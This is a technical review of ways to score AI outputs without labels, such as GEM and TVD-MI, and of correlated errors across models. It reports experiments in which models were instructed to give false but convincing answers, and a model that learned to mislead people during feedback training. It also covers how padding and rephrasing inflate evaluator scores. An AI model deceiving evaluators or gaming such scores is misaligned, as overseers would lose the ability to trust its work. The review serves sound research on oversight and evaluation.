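Using several different models as peers would help if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some of the excess is expected, because question writers include wrong options that would also tempt people. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

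Shared mistakes raise a shared-information score. Suppose two models answer questions with four equally popular options. Both are right on 60% of questions, only one is right on 20%, and both are wrong on 20%. If they choose their wrong options at random, their TVD-MI is 0.42. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it rises to 0.47, although neither model is more accurate.

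Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that newer models still fail together. On open-ended mathematics, every model failed on the same 5.2% of the questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors.

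In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two Claude models often gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and did so with high confidence. The sample was only 46 questions, and for a third Claude model, Opus 4.7, agreement on wrong answers was not statistically significantly above chance.

People's errors seem less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from earlier research on other questions.

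Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models loses in this way. If k judges have an average correlation of φ̄ between their errors, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 annotators, and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore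 be reasonable minority readings.

Choosing peers from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, independent models would both accept 1% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 4.2%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 3.3%.

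Gorbett and colleagues measured such a reduction in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, so the models' individual accuracy mattered more than their family.

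Logical contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The contradiction exposes those six shared errors. If both models reject the true claim in the other four pairs, their answers are consistent and can't be distinguished from correct ones by this test.

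Open-ended writing has no wrong options to count. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They also found that one idea dominated, with 80.5% of responses mentioning a river, but they found many smaller groups instead of a single second cluster.

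They also objected to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. Two responses to the same prompt passed the threshold for "similar" 20% to 32% of the time even when they expressed different ideas. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains to be explained. Neither paper has a human baseline, so it isn't clear how much of that similarity is specific to models. TVD-MI also uses answers about other sources as its baseline, and two models would score higher on it if both chose a river.

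### Comparing a summary with its source

A summary can be compared directly with the article it summarises. In 1998, Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin proposed a game in which three people guess an article letter by letter. One can see the article, another only the summary, and the third neither. A good summary should save the second person many guesses. The game proved too slow because guessing without help sometimes took over three hours.

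Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the people with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. If I(D) is the article's total surprise, −log p(D), and I(D | S) is its surprise when the prompt includes the summary, then their Shannon Score is

$$s(D,S)=\frac{I(D)-I(D\mid S)}{I(D)-I(D\mid D)}$$

The numerator is the pointwise mutual information between the article and the summary, calculated as in GEM but with the article in place of the peer answer. The denominator is the improvement from putting the article itself in the prompt.

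In one example, an article about a whale's record-breaking migration has a surprise of 580. A good one-sentence summary lowers it to 482, and the article itself lowers it to 52. The summary's score is its reduction divided by the article's, 98/528, or 0.19. A nonsensical sentence that reuses words from the article lowers the surprise to 540 and scores 0.08, so it gets about two-fifths of the good summary's score just by mentioning the right things.

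The formula treats the article as its own best summary, with a score of 1. In a test on 100 articles, none of the human-written summaries scored above 0.4. Longer summaries also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43 between score and length across 1,700 machine-written summaries.

In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) estimate mutual information for a whole summarisation system instead of a single summary. They convert each article and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fit probability distributions to the embeddings and calculate how much the articles and summaries reveal about each other.

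Their argument for this measure is that someone who reads only the summary should reach the same decisions as someone who reads the article. Suppose the decision is a classification that depends only on the article T. Darrin and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate possible from the summary S, written P_e, satisfies

$$R^{-1}\bigl(I(T;S)\bigr)\;\le\;P_e\;\le\;1-\kappa\,e^{I(T;S)}$$

The function on the left gives the lowest error rate that this amount of information could allow, and κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the summaries. More information lowers both bounds, but neither constrains the error rate much for real texts. Answering an evenly balanced yes-or-no question takes at most 0.69 nats, so the lower bound is zero for any summary with more information than that. The upper bound must also hold for tasks as hard as identifying the exact article, which makes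 κ tiny. For articles with an entropy of 580 nats and summaries that supply 98 of them, the upper bound may guarantee a success rate of only e⁻⁴⁸².

The case for COSMIC therefore rests on its experiments. Darrin and colleagues ran classifiers for sentiment, emotion, policy area and AI authorship on articles and their summaries, and recorded how often the labels differed. COSMIC's correlation with how well systems preserved the labels ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. BERTScore, an older metric that compares representations of the words in two texts, did better on all four (0.58 to 0.75), though sometimes only slightly. COSMIC was better at predicting whether the embeddings of articles and summaries were similar (0.81 against 0.61), but it is itself calculated from embeddings.

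### The evaluator model as a hidden reference

Deutsch and colleagues object to any metric that uses only the source and the output. Such a metric scores every possible output, so some output must have the highest score. In effect, the metric contains a model that would write that output. Other systems score well when their outputs resemble this model's, and a system that writes better can lose points for the improvements.

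One example from Deutsch and colleagues uses Prism-src, which scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, given the original. In the German original, a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means a male cat. When they searched for a high-scoring translation, they got one in which the man has "one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6.

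They then used the high-scoring outputs as reference answers and compared other systems' outputs with them. The resulting scores closely matched those from the supposedly reference-free metrics. The average correlation was 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on human ratings. It was 0.88 for QuestEval, which scores summaries by generating and answering questions. Scoring outputs with these metrics was therefore much like comparing them with a reference answer written by a model.

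Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, had already looked for this bias in Prism. They found no strong tendency to overrate systems whose translations resembled Prism's own, even though its underlying model was only an average translator. Deutsch and colleagues reply that resemblance does raise a system's score, even if it didn't distort the rankings in that study. These findings are compatible because resembling a decent translator can be a good sign among ordinary systems, but it becomes a poor guide to quality once systems are better than that translator.

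Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to study how models behave, and paying for human references to measure progress. They accept that some qualities, such as fluency or faithfulness to the source, don't need a reference.

Their argument doesn't apply directly to GEM, whose score also depends on a peer's review that the candidate hasn't seen. But if GPT-4o wrote all the peer reviews, the best strategy would be to write what GPT-4o would write, and the same objection would apply.

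The evaluator model might also favour text in its own style. Xu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rephrase human reviews without changing their meaning. GEM scores didn't rise significantly, even when Llama 3.1 both rephrased the reviews and evaluated them. When GPT-4o judged the reviews directly, it scored both models' versions higher than the originals. GEM's rewriting step probably explains the difference.

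### Running the same model again

In September 2026, Robertson proposed a method that replaces peers with replicas, which are further independent runs of the same model. It estimates how much information a report contains about its task, as COSMIC does for summaries, but the evaluator never has to read the task. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random, run the model on it, and keep the report.
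2. Run the model on the same task until a new report matches the first one. Call the number of runs τ_same.
3. Run the model on freshly drawn tasks, once each, until a report matches the first one. Call the number of runs τ_fresh.

A report that is specific to its task will soon recur on that task but take a long time to appear on others. The first payment formula turns this difference into an estimate of Shannon information:

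$$W_{\text{Shannon}}=H_{\tau_{\text{fresh}}-1}-H_{\tau_{\text{same}}-1},\qquad H_m=1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1m$$

H stands for a harmonic number here, not an entropy, and H₀ is zero. The second formula needs only one repeat on the same task:

$$W_{\text{Pearson}}=\begin{cases}\tau_{\text{fresh}}-1 & \text{if the repeat matches}\\ -1 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

If the first repeat matches and the third fresh task produces a match, the Shannon payment is 1 + ½ − 0 = 1.5, and the Pearson payment is 2.

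These formulas work because waiting times can be used to estimate probabilities. If each run matches with probability p, the waiting time averages 1/p and the harmonic number averages −ln p, the report's surprise. Let q be the report's probability on its own task and p its probability across all tasks. The Shannon payment then averages ln(q/p), the pointwise mutual information between the task and the report, and the Pearson payment averages q/p − 1. Averaged over tasks and reports, the Pearson payment gives Pearson mutual information, the f-mutual information with f(t) = (t − 1)². An unbiased estimate of Shannon information is possible here because the number of runs varies.

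A simple example is a model that reports a fair coin toss and is wrong 10% of the time. Its report contains 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37 nats about the toss. Two replicas disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time, so they share only 0.69 − 0.47 = 0.22 nats. As with the two reviewers, the shared information underestimates how much information each report contains about the task.

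The waiting times give the right answer. If the first report is correct, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, so the Shannon payment averages ln 1.8, or 0.59. If it is wrong, q is 0.1 and the payment averages ln 0.2, or −1.61. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. The Pearson payment averages 0.64.

In this example, the Shannon payment takes five runs on average and the Pearson payment takes 3.64. With m possible reports, the averages can reach 2m + 1 for Shannon and m + 2 for Pearson. The Pearson payment takes fewer runs, but its value can vary enormously. If a model correctly reports an event that occurs in one task out of a thousand, the Pearson payment takes four runs on average, but its variance is at least 999.

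Like the collision estimator, this method can't rely on a whole review recurring word for word, so the evaluator needs a rule for which reviews count as the same. The rule has to sort all possible reviews into separate groups, so if review A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. A rule that breaks this requirement scores zero, and a language model that judges whether two reviews make the same point may well break it. Using fewer groups makes matches quicker to find but preserves less information.

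The runs must also be independent, and the model must not change its behaviour in response to earlier runs. Robertson's main theorems are computer-checked, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on language models.

Even a perfect estimate of shared information measures only how well a report identifies its task. A model that repeats the task gets the highest possible score, and so would a "review" consisting only of the paper's title, if no two papers had the same title. A model that always reports the opposite of the coin toss earns 0.69 nats, while the mostly correct model earns 0.37.

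Using human peers doesn't remove the problem of copying, because no independent review can contain more information about a peer's review than the paper itself does. GEM-S reduces the reward for copying. In the replica method, the matching rule could compare only the criticisms in reviews, so all copies of papers would fall into one group and score zero. But someone would then have to decide in advance which parts of a review matter.

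## How well do the scores agree with human grades and correct answers?

A method can estimate shared information accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. The direct check is to score outputs without labels, then compare the scores with grades or answer keys that the method never used. Xu and colleagues did this for GEM with an instructor's grades, and Qiu and colleagues did it for their own method with exam questions. Robertson and Koyejo had neither grades nor an answer key, and instead tested whether TVD-MI could separate the work of models told to do a task well from that of models told to do it badly. Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, but a comparison from August 2026 includes newer ones.

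### Reviews that an instructor graded

The grades for GEM came from a graduate class on machine learning. Students reviewed one another's 30 project proposals, and an instructor graded each of about 180 reviews A, B or C for the quality of its written feedback. Llama 3.1 8B scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal. For GEM-S, GPT-4o first wrote a short abstract of each proposal.

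| Measure | Rank correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.54 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.43 |
| GEM without the rewriting step | 0.30 |
| BLEU | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 |

GEM-S did far better than the word-counting measures and slightly worse than the judge. With so few reviews, the true correlation for GEM-S could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.58, so we can't tell whether GEM-S or the judge is better. The grades also come from one person.

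Length may explain part of the result. Xu and colleagues also tested a version of BARTScore, an older measure based on language model probabilities, and found a correlation of −0.51 with the instructor's grades. In their other experiments, this version's scores rose when they deleted half of a review's sentences and fell when they added filler, so it gives shorter reviews higher scores. The instructor therefore probably gave better grades to longer reviews, and a simple word count might have predicted the grades about as well as GEM-S did. Xu and colleagues don't report a result for length alone.

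The rewriting model matters too. When Llama 3.2 90B replaced GPT-4o in that step, GEM's correlation with the grades fell from 0.43 to 0.27.

### Deleted sentences and abstract-only reviews

A second experiment needed no human grades because Xu and colleagues deliberately made some reviews worse. For each of 300 ICLR 2023 papers, they took one human review as the candidate and two others as peer answers. They made the candidate worse by deleting every other sentence, by deleting those sentences and having GPT-4o fill the gaps, or by replacing the whole review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the paper's abstract alone.

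The table gives the change in average score as Cohen's d, which is that change divided by the typical spread of the scores. A good measure should have negative numbers throughout.

| Measure | Half the sentences deleted | Deleted and filled in | Written from the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| GEM-S | −0.41 | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o as judge | −1.29 | −0.42 | +0.72 |

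The judge was much more sensitive to missing sentences, but it preferred the reviews whose author had never seen the paper. GEM-S penalised these reviews most, as expected of a measure that gives no credit for repeating the abstract.

The abstract-only test removes knowledge of the full paper, but it also replaces a person's writing with Claude's, so Claude's thoroughness or style may have raised the scores. Comparing these reviews with ones Claude wrote from the full paper would have separated the two explanations. This test is also the only one of the three that the data processing inequality doesn't cover, because Claude took its information from the paper's abstract instead of from the original review.

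GEM's scores change reliably on average, but the changes are small for single reviews. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that a randomly chosen intact review outscores a randomly chosen damaged one only 61% of the time. The effect was also small for Yelp restaurant reviews. Replacing a review with one of a different restaurant should remove nearly all the specific information it shares with other reviews of the original restaurant, yet GEM's average score fell by only 0.52 standard deviations and the GPT-4o judge's by 0.20.

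### GRE-bench

Xu and colleagues then used GEM to rank 20 language models by the reviews they wrote of the same ICLR papers. They call this ranking GRE-bench. Each model received the full text and had to write a summary, at least four strengths, at least four weaknesses and some questions. Here are some of the scores in nats, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as evaluator:

| Model | GEM | GEM-S, abstract | GEM-S, abstract and author-stated points |
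|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude 2 | 20.0 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

Several of the larger models scored above the average human reviewer in the first two columns. Human reviewers came first only in the third, where the prompt already contains the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors mention. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat these points, while busy reviewers leave out what the authors have already admitted. Another possible reason is that the peer answers were also written by humans, who share habits and preferences with other reviewers, and GEM counts anything that helps predict a peer's answer.

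Larger models usually outscored smaller ones from the same family, and newer versions usually outscored older ones, which the GEM paper presents as evidence for the measure. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo under plain GEM and below Claude 2, from 2023, in two of the three columns. R1 may have written less informative reviews, or it may have raised good points that human reviewers didn't. GEM can't distinguish these possibilities, and nobody graded the reviews. The ranking agreed more with HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (a correlation of 0.74), than with tests of mathematics (0.37) or programming (0.36).

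### TVD-MI in ten domains

Robertson and Koyejo took 100 to 500 items from each of two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one set of ICLR papers. They wrote 29 or 30 sets of instructions per domain and sorted them into two groups. "Good faith" instructions asked for accurate work, sometimes in an unusual style such as poetry, and "problematic" instructions asked for distortions or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini followed the instructions and served as both the TVD-MI evaluator and the LLM judge.

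The two measures of success were Cohen's d between the good-faith and problematic groups, and AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good pair scores higher than a randomly chosen bad pair. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give. A good pair had two accurate outputs, and a bad pair had one accurate and one problematic output.

| Domain | TVD-MI, d | Judge with source, d | Judge without source, d | TVD-MI, AUC | Judge with source, AUC |
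|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (news translation) | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Opus Books (literary translation) | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| SAMSum (dialogues) | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PubMed (medicine) | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Multi-News (several articles) | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| BillSum (legislation) | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
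| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reddit TIFU (anecdotes) | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| XSum (very short summaries) | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ICLR (peer review) | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Asking GPT-4o-mini whether two outputs shared a source worked much better than asking it which output was better without showing it the source. When asked the second question, it preferred the problematic outputs on average in three domains.

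Showing the judge the source closed much of its gap with TVD-MI, and the judge had the larger effect size on PubMed and Opus Books. Robertson and Koyejo repeated the experiment on only these two domains with Llama 3.3 70B as evaluator and judge. The judge with the source again had the larger effect size, 9.68 versus 6.71 on 100 PubMed items and 4.74 versus 1.85 on 30 Opus Books items. On Opus Books, even a simple comparison of embeddings had a larger effect size (2.23) than TVD-MI, although the sample was too small to rank the two. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test the larger model on any domain where TVD-MI had outperformed the judge, so TVD-MI's advantage in those domains may depend on using a small model.

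In peer review, TVD-MI was barely better than chance at classifying pairs. A measure that used Llama's token probabilities, much as GEM does, had an AUC of 0.48, and GPPM's was 0.42. These results are hard to reconcile with GEM's success on reviews from the same conference. One difference is that GEM used a rewriting step, which raised its correlation with the instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43, while Robertson and Koyejo describe none. Another is that their peer answers came almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini.

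### Why the effect sizes are so much larger than the accuracy

Researchers often call a d of 0.8 large, so a d of 6 suggests almost perfect separation. But an AUC of 0.75 means that one comparison in four ranks the two items in the wrong order. Both results can be true because the effect size comes from averages over many comparisons, while the AUC for TVD-MI comes from single pairs.

Suppose scores for good and bad pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are δ = 0.87 standard deviations apart. A random good pair then beats a random bad pair 73% of the time. Now suppose we average k independent comparisons from each group for every document. The noise shrinks while the gap stays the same, so the effect size of the difference between the two averages becomes

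$$d=\delta\sqrt{k/2}$$

With k = 72, d is 0.87 × 6, or 5.2. The real comparisons weren't independent, but each document had 870 of them, so effect sizes around this large are unsurprising. The two figures also differ because AUC leaves out the outputs with unusual styles.

The effect size is a reliable guide when you want to know which of two prompts produces more faithful summaries and can run hundreds of comparisons per document. If you have only one summary and one peer answer, performance is likely to be closer to the AUC. Even the AUC may be optimistic, because every pair in that test contained at least one accurate output, while a real peer answer may be as bad as the candidate.

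The judge had an advantage in this test because its AUC used each output's average win rate against all the others. Robertson and Koyejo used the average because the judge's single verdicts performed poorly. After registering their study plan, they also added the AUC analysis, expanded the study from three domains to ten, and merged four categories of instructions into two. They disclose all of these changes.

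### Who decided which outputs were good?

No human grader read the outputs. Robertson and Koyejo assigned each set of instructions to a category and gave each output the same category as its instructions, whether or not GPT-4o-mini had followed them.

Some of the assignments are debatable. The "overly positive" reviewer is excessively enthusiastic and glosses over limitations, but counts as good faith on the grounds that enthusiasm is a style. A reviewer who constantly makes unfair comparisons with other work also counts as good faith. In translation, instructions to add numbers and statistics "where possible" count as faithful, while translating into words a child could understand counts as low effort, though many readers would sort these the other way round.

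The categories fit what TVD-MI measures. An overly positive review can include many details from the paper, and a child's version of a sentence loses some of the sentence's details. The experiment is therefore good evidence that TVD-MI detects missing or altered details, but weaker evidence that its scores match human judgments of quality.

### Exam questions with known answers

Qiu and colleagues had a clearer standard of correctness, the answer keys to several public tests, which they used only to check the results. They combined the tests into a set of 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics and medicine to law and philosophy, and turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

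The evaluator model first receives three other questions with two participants' answers. As in GEM, it then scores the first participant's answer to a new question by how much it helps predict the second participant's answer. The answers are not rewritten, and they include the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

The participants in the main accuracy test were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the evaluator was Mistral 7B. Larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and accuracy depended heavily on the subject:

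| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All subjects | 0.50 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. A user without an answer key could not have noticed this. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested for deception. They suggest that models' prior expectations may differ more outside the sciences.

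The figures for single subjects may be too high or too low. Each data point is an average for one model in one domain, so three models and 85 domains give only 255 points, and a subject such as physics probably accounts for few of them. These averages also don't show how well the score works on individual answers.

### Weaker evaluators and deception

Qiu and colleagues ran several copies of the same model and told some of them to give false but convincing answers. They tested how well the scores predicted which copies were honest, using evaluators with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Surprisingly, the scores generally predicted honesty better when the evaluator was much smaller than the participants, including when it was less than a hundredth of their size. LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

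The explanation compares the evaluator to a juror who hears from an informant and then tries to predict what one person will say. A juror who can work out the answer alone has little use for the informant, but one who can't has to rely on them, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. This widens the gap between the honest and dishonest informants' scores, which makes the lie easier to detect.

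The results might only reflect that honest answers resemble one another and outnumber the lies. To test this, Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. The trend persisted in both cases, although a deceptive majority can reverse the scores (see the next section).

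Another of their tests shows a less regular pattern. It paired one honest and one deceptive copy of a model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. Here are the results for three of the six participant models:

| Evaluator | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 79% | 80% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 77% | 75% | 79% |
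| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 65% | 53% |

The small evaluators did well, but so did the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen favoured the liar when the participants were copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but not when they were copies of Mistral 7B. The best result, 81%, came from the larger Qwen evaluating a participant about a fifth of its size, even though using an evaluator smaller than the participant is supposed to help. Size isn't the only thing that matters, so anyone using the method would need to try several evaluators on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

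### When correct answers score lower

An honest answer can still be wrong. Qiu and colleagues also measured how scores for individual answers correlated with correctness, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Evaluator or judge size | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
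| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Judges improved with size, while peer prediction got worse. With a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

Qiu and colleagues point out that using a yes-or-no label lowers the correlation with a continuous score, even when the score separates the labels perfectly. This effect is too small to explain a correlation of 0.19, much less a negative one, because a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80. The juror analogy doesn't explain such correlations either, because an evaluator with no use for the informant should give scores near zero.

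One possible explanation is that wrong answers are more surprising. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. Both are right on 85%, both make the same mistake on 5%, and exactly one is wrong on the remaining 10%. Suppose the evaluator knows the right answers and these probabilities. The chance that the second model is right rises from 90% to only 94% when the first is right, but falls to 50% when the first is wrong. On average, a correct answer scores 0.01 nats and a wrong one 0.51.

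This doesn't contradict the theorems about honesty, which don't promise that a correct answer will outscore another model's honest mistake.

### A retest in 2026

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared GEM and TVD-MI on the same data, with newer models as judges. The study shares authors with the original GEM paper but is an independent test of TVD-MI. It introduces a version of TVD-MI that splits the peer answer into individual claims. The judge checks whether the candidate answer supports each claim, then repeats this with claims from an answer to a different task.

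| Measure | Student reviews, original class | Student reviews, second set | News summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TVD-MI, single claims | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

These are rank correlations with human ratings. The judges had the highest correlations on all four datasets. GEM's correlation on the original class was almost identical to its earlier result, but GEM did poorly outside peer review. Only the original class tests scoring against answers of unknown quality, because the other three datasets supplied approved reference answers. BLEU's correlation on the original class rose from 0.02 to 0.26 between the two studies, so implementation details can matter a great deal.

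TVD-MI had a correlation of only 0.14 on news summaries, compared with an AUC of about 0.76 in the earlier experiments. Separating faithful summaries from deliberately bad ones is easier than ranking ordinary summaries by human preference. The retest also based each score on just two yes-or-no answers, one for a matched pair and one for a mismatched pair, which allows only three possible scores. The original experiments averaged comparisons with 29 other outputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such noisy scores can hide a real correlation.

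They also repeated the damage tests, with six kinds of damage and seven datasets, including reviews from ICLR 2026. The average TVD-MI score did not fall significantly in 15 of the 37 tests, compared with 5 for GEM, 3 for the single-claim version and between 4 and 10 for each of the four LLM judges. In five of the seven datasets, TVD-MI did not detect the loss when a model compressed an answer to a small fraction of its length (about a tenth in the example given). This fits the earlier finding that TVD-MI has little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones, because a few specific details are often enough to identify the source.

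The newer judges still preferred some superficial answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote summaries from only the headline and opening paragraph, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 0.28 standard deviations higher than the originals. For medical questions, the superficial version was an answer that Haiku wrote from the question alone, and the increase was 1.18 standard deviations. But medical chatbots normally answer from the question alone, and Haiku may have written better answers than those in the dataset, so some of the preference counted as a failure in this test may be justified.

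## How can the scores be gamed?

A judge's tendency to favor superficial answers becomes a bigger problem once the people or models being scored know about it. Unlike judges, scores based on shared information are protected by the data processing inequality, but only if the evaluator estimates the information accurately, writers change only their finished reports, and the peer answers come from someone independent. Each way of gaming the scores breaks at least one of these conditions.

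### Rewording and padding

Rewording a review adds no information about the paper, so it can't raise the true mutual information with a peer's review. It can still raise the estimate. In their 2026 comparison of measures, Xu and colleagues work out the most that a writer could gain. Suppose the average score is within ε of the true information, both for the original reviews and for every altered version. An alteration σ can then raise the average score by at most 2ε:

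$$\mathbb E[S(\sigma(X),Y)]\le \mathbb E[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon$$

For example, honest reviews might share 25 nats with a peer's reviews but score only 20, because the evaluator misses some connections. If rewording the reviews loses one nat but makes the evaluator overestimate the remaining 24 by 5, the score rises from 20 to 29. The bound is useful only if ε is small for everything a writer might try, and the paper warns that ε may be large for text unlike what the evaluator model usually handles.

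The original GEM study tested two ways of manipulating scores on 300 reviews of ICLR papers. Xu and colleagues either had GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 rephrase each review, or added the same meaningless sentences to every section. The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations.

| Scoring method | GPT-4o rephrasing | Llama 3.1 rephrasing | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
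| GEM | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| GEM, with Llama 3.2 rewriting | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| GEM-S, with Llama 3.2 rewriting | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.11 |

The judge's increases are small but statistically significant. Earlier research had found that meaningless padding can raise human evaluators' scores too.

GEM's resistance depends on its rewriting step. When Llama 3.2 90B did the rewriting instead of GPT-4o, padding and Llama 3.1's rephrasing raised GEM scores at least as much as they had raised the judge's. The effect of skipping the rewriting is unclear, because the published table gives that version of GEM the same three numbers for these tests as for the tests with damaged reviews, presumably a copying error.

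The 2026 comparison added four tests that made a review's opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. LLM judges were vulnerable to manipulation. The information measures were less vulnerable, and one that checks claims separately was the most robust overall. A measure passed a test if its average score didn't rise significantly. A noisy measure can pass because a real increase is hard to detect, which may have helped TVD-MI.

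Padding can also consist of meaningful complaints that people make about many papers. Suppose 30% of peers ask for more baselines, and the evaluator model's probability for this request is correct. If the same request in the candidate's review raises that probability to 60%, a candidate who always makes the request loses 0.18 nats on average, because most peers don't make it. But if the evaluator starts at only 5% and the candidate's request raises this to the correct 30%, the candidate gains 0.32 nats on average just for correcting the evaluator's estimate of how reviewers usually write.

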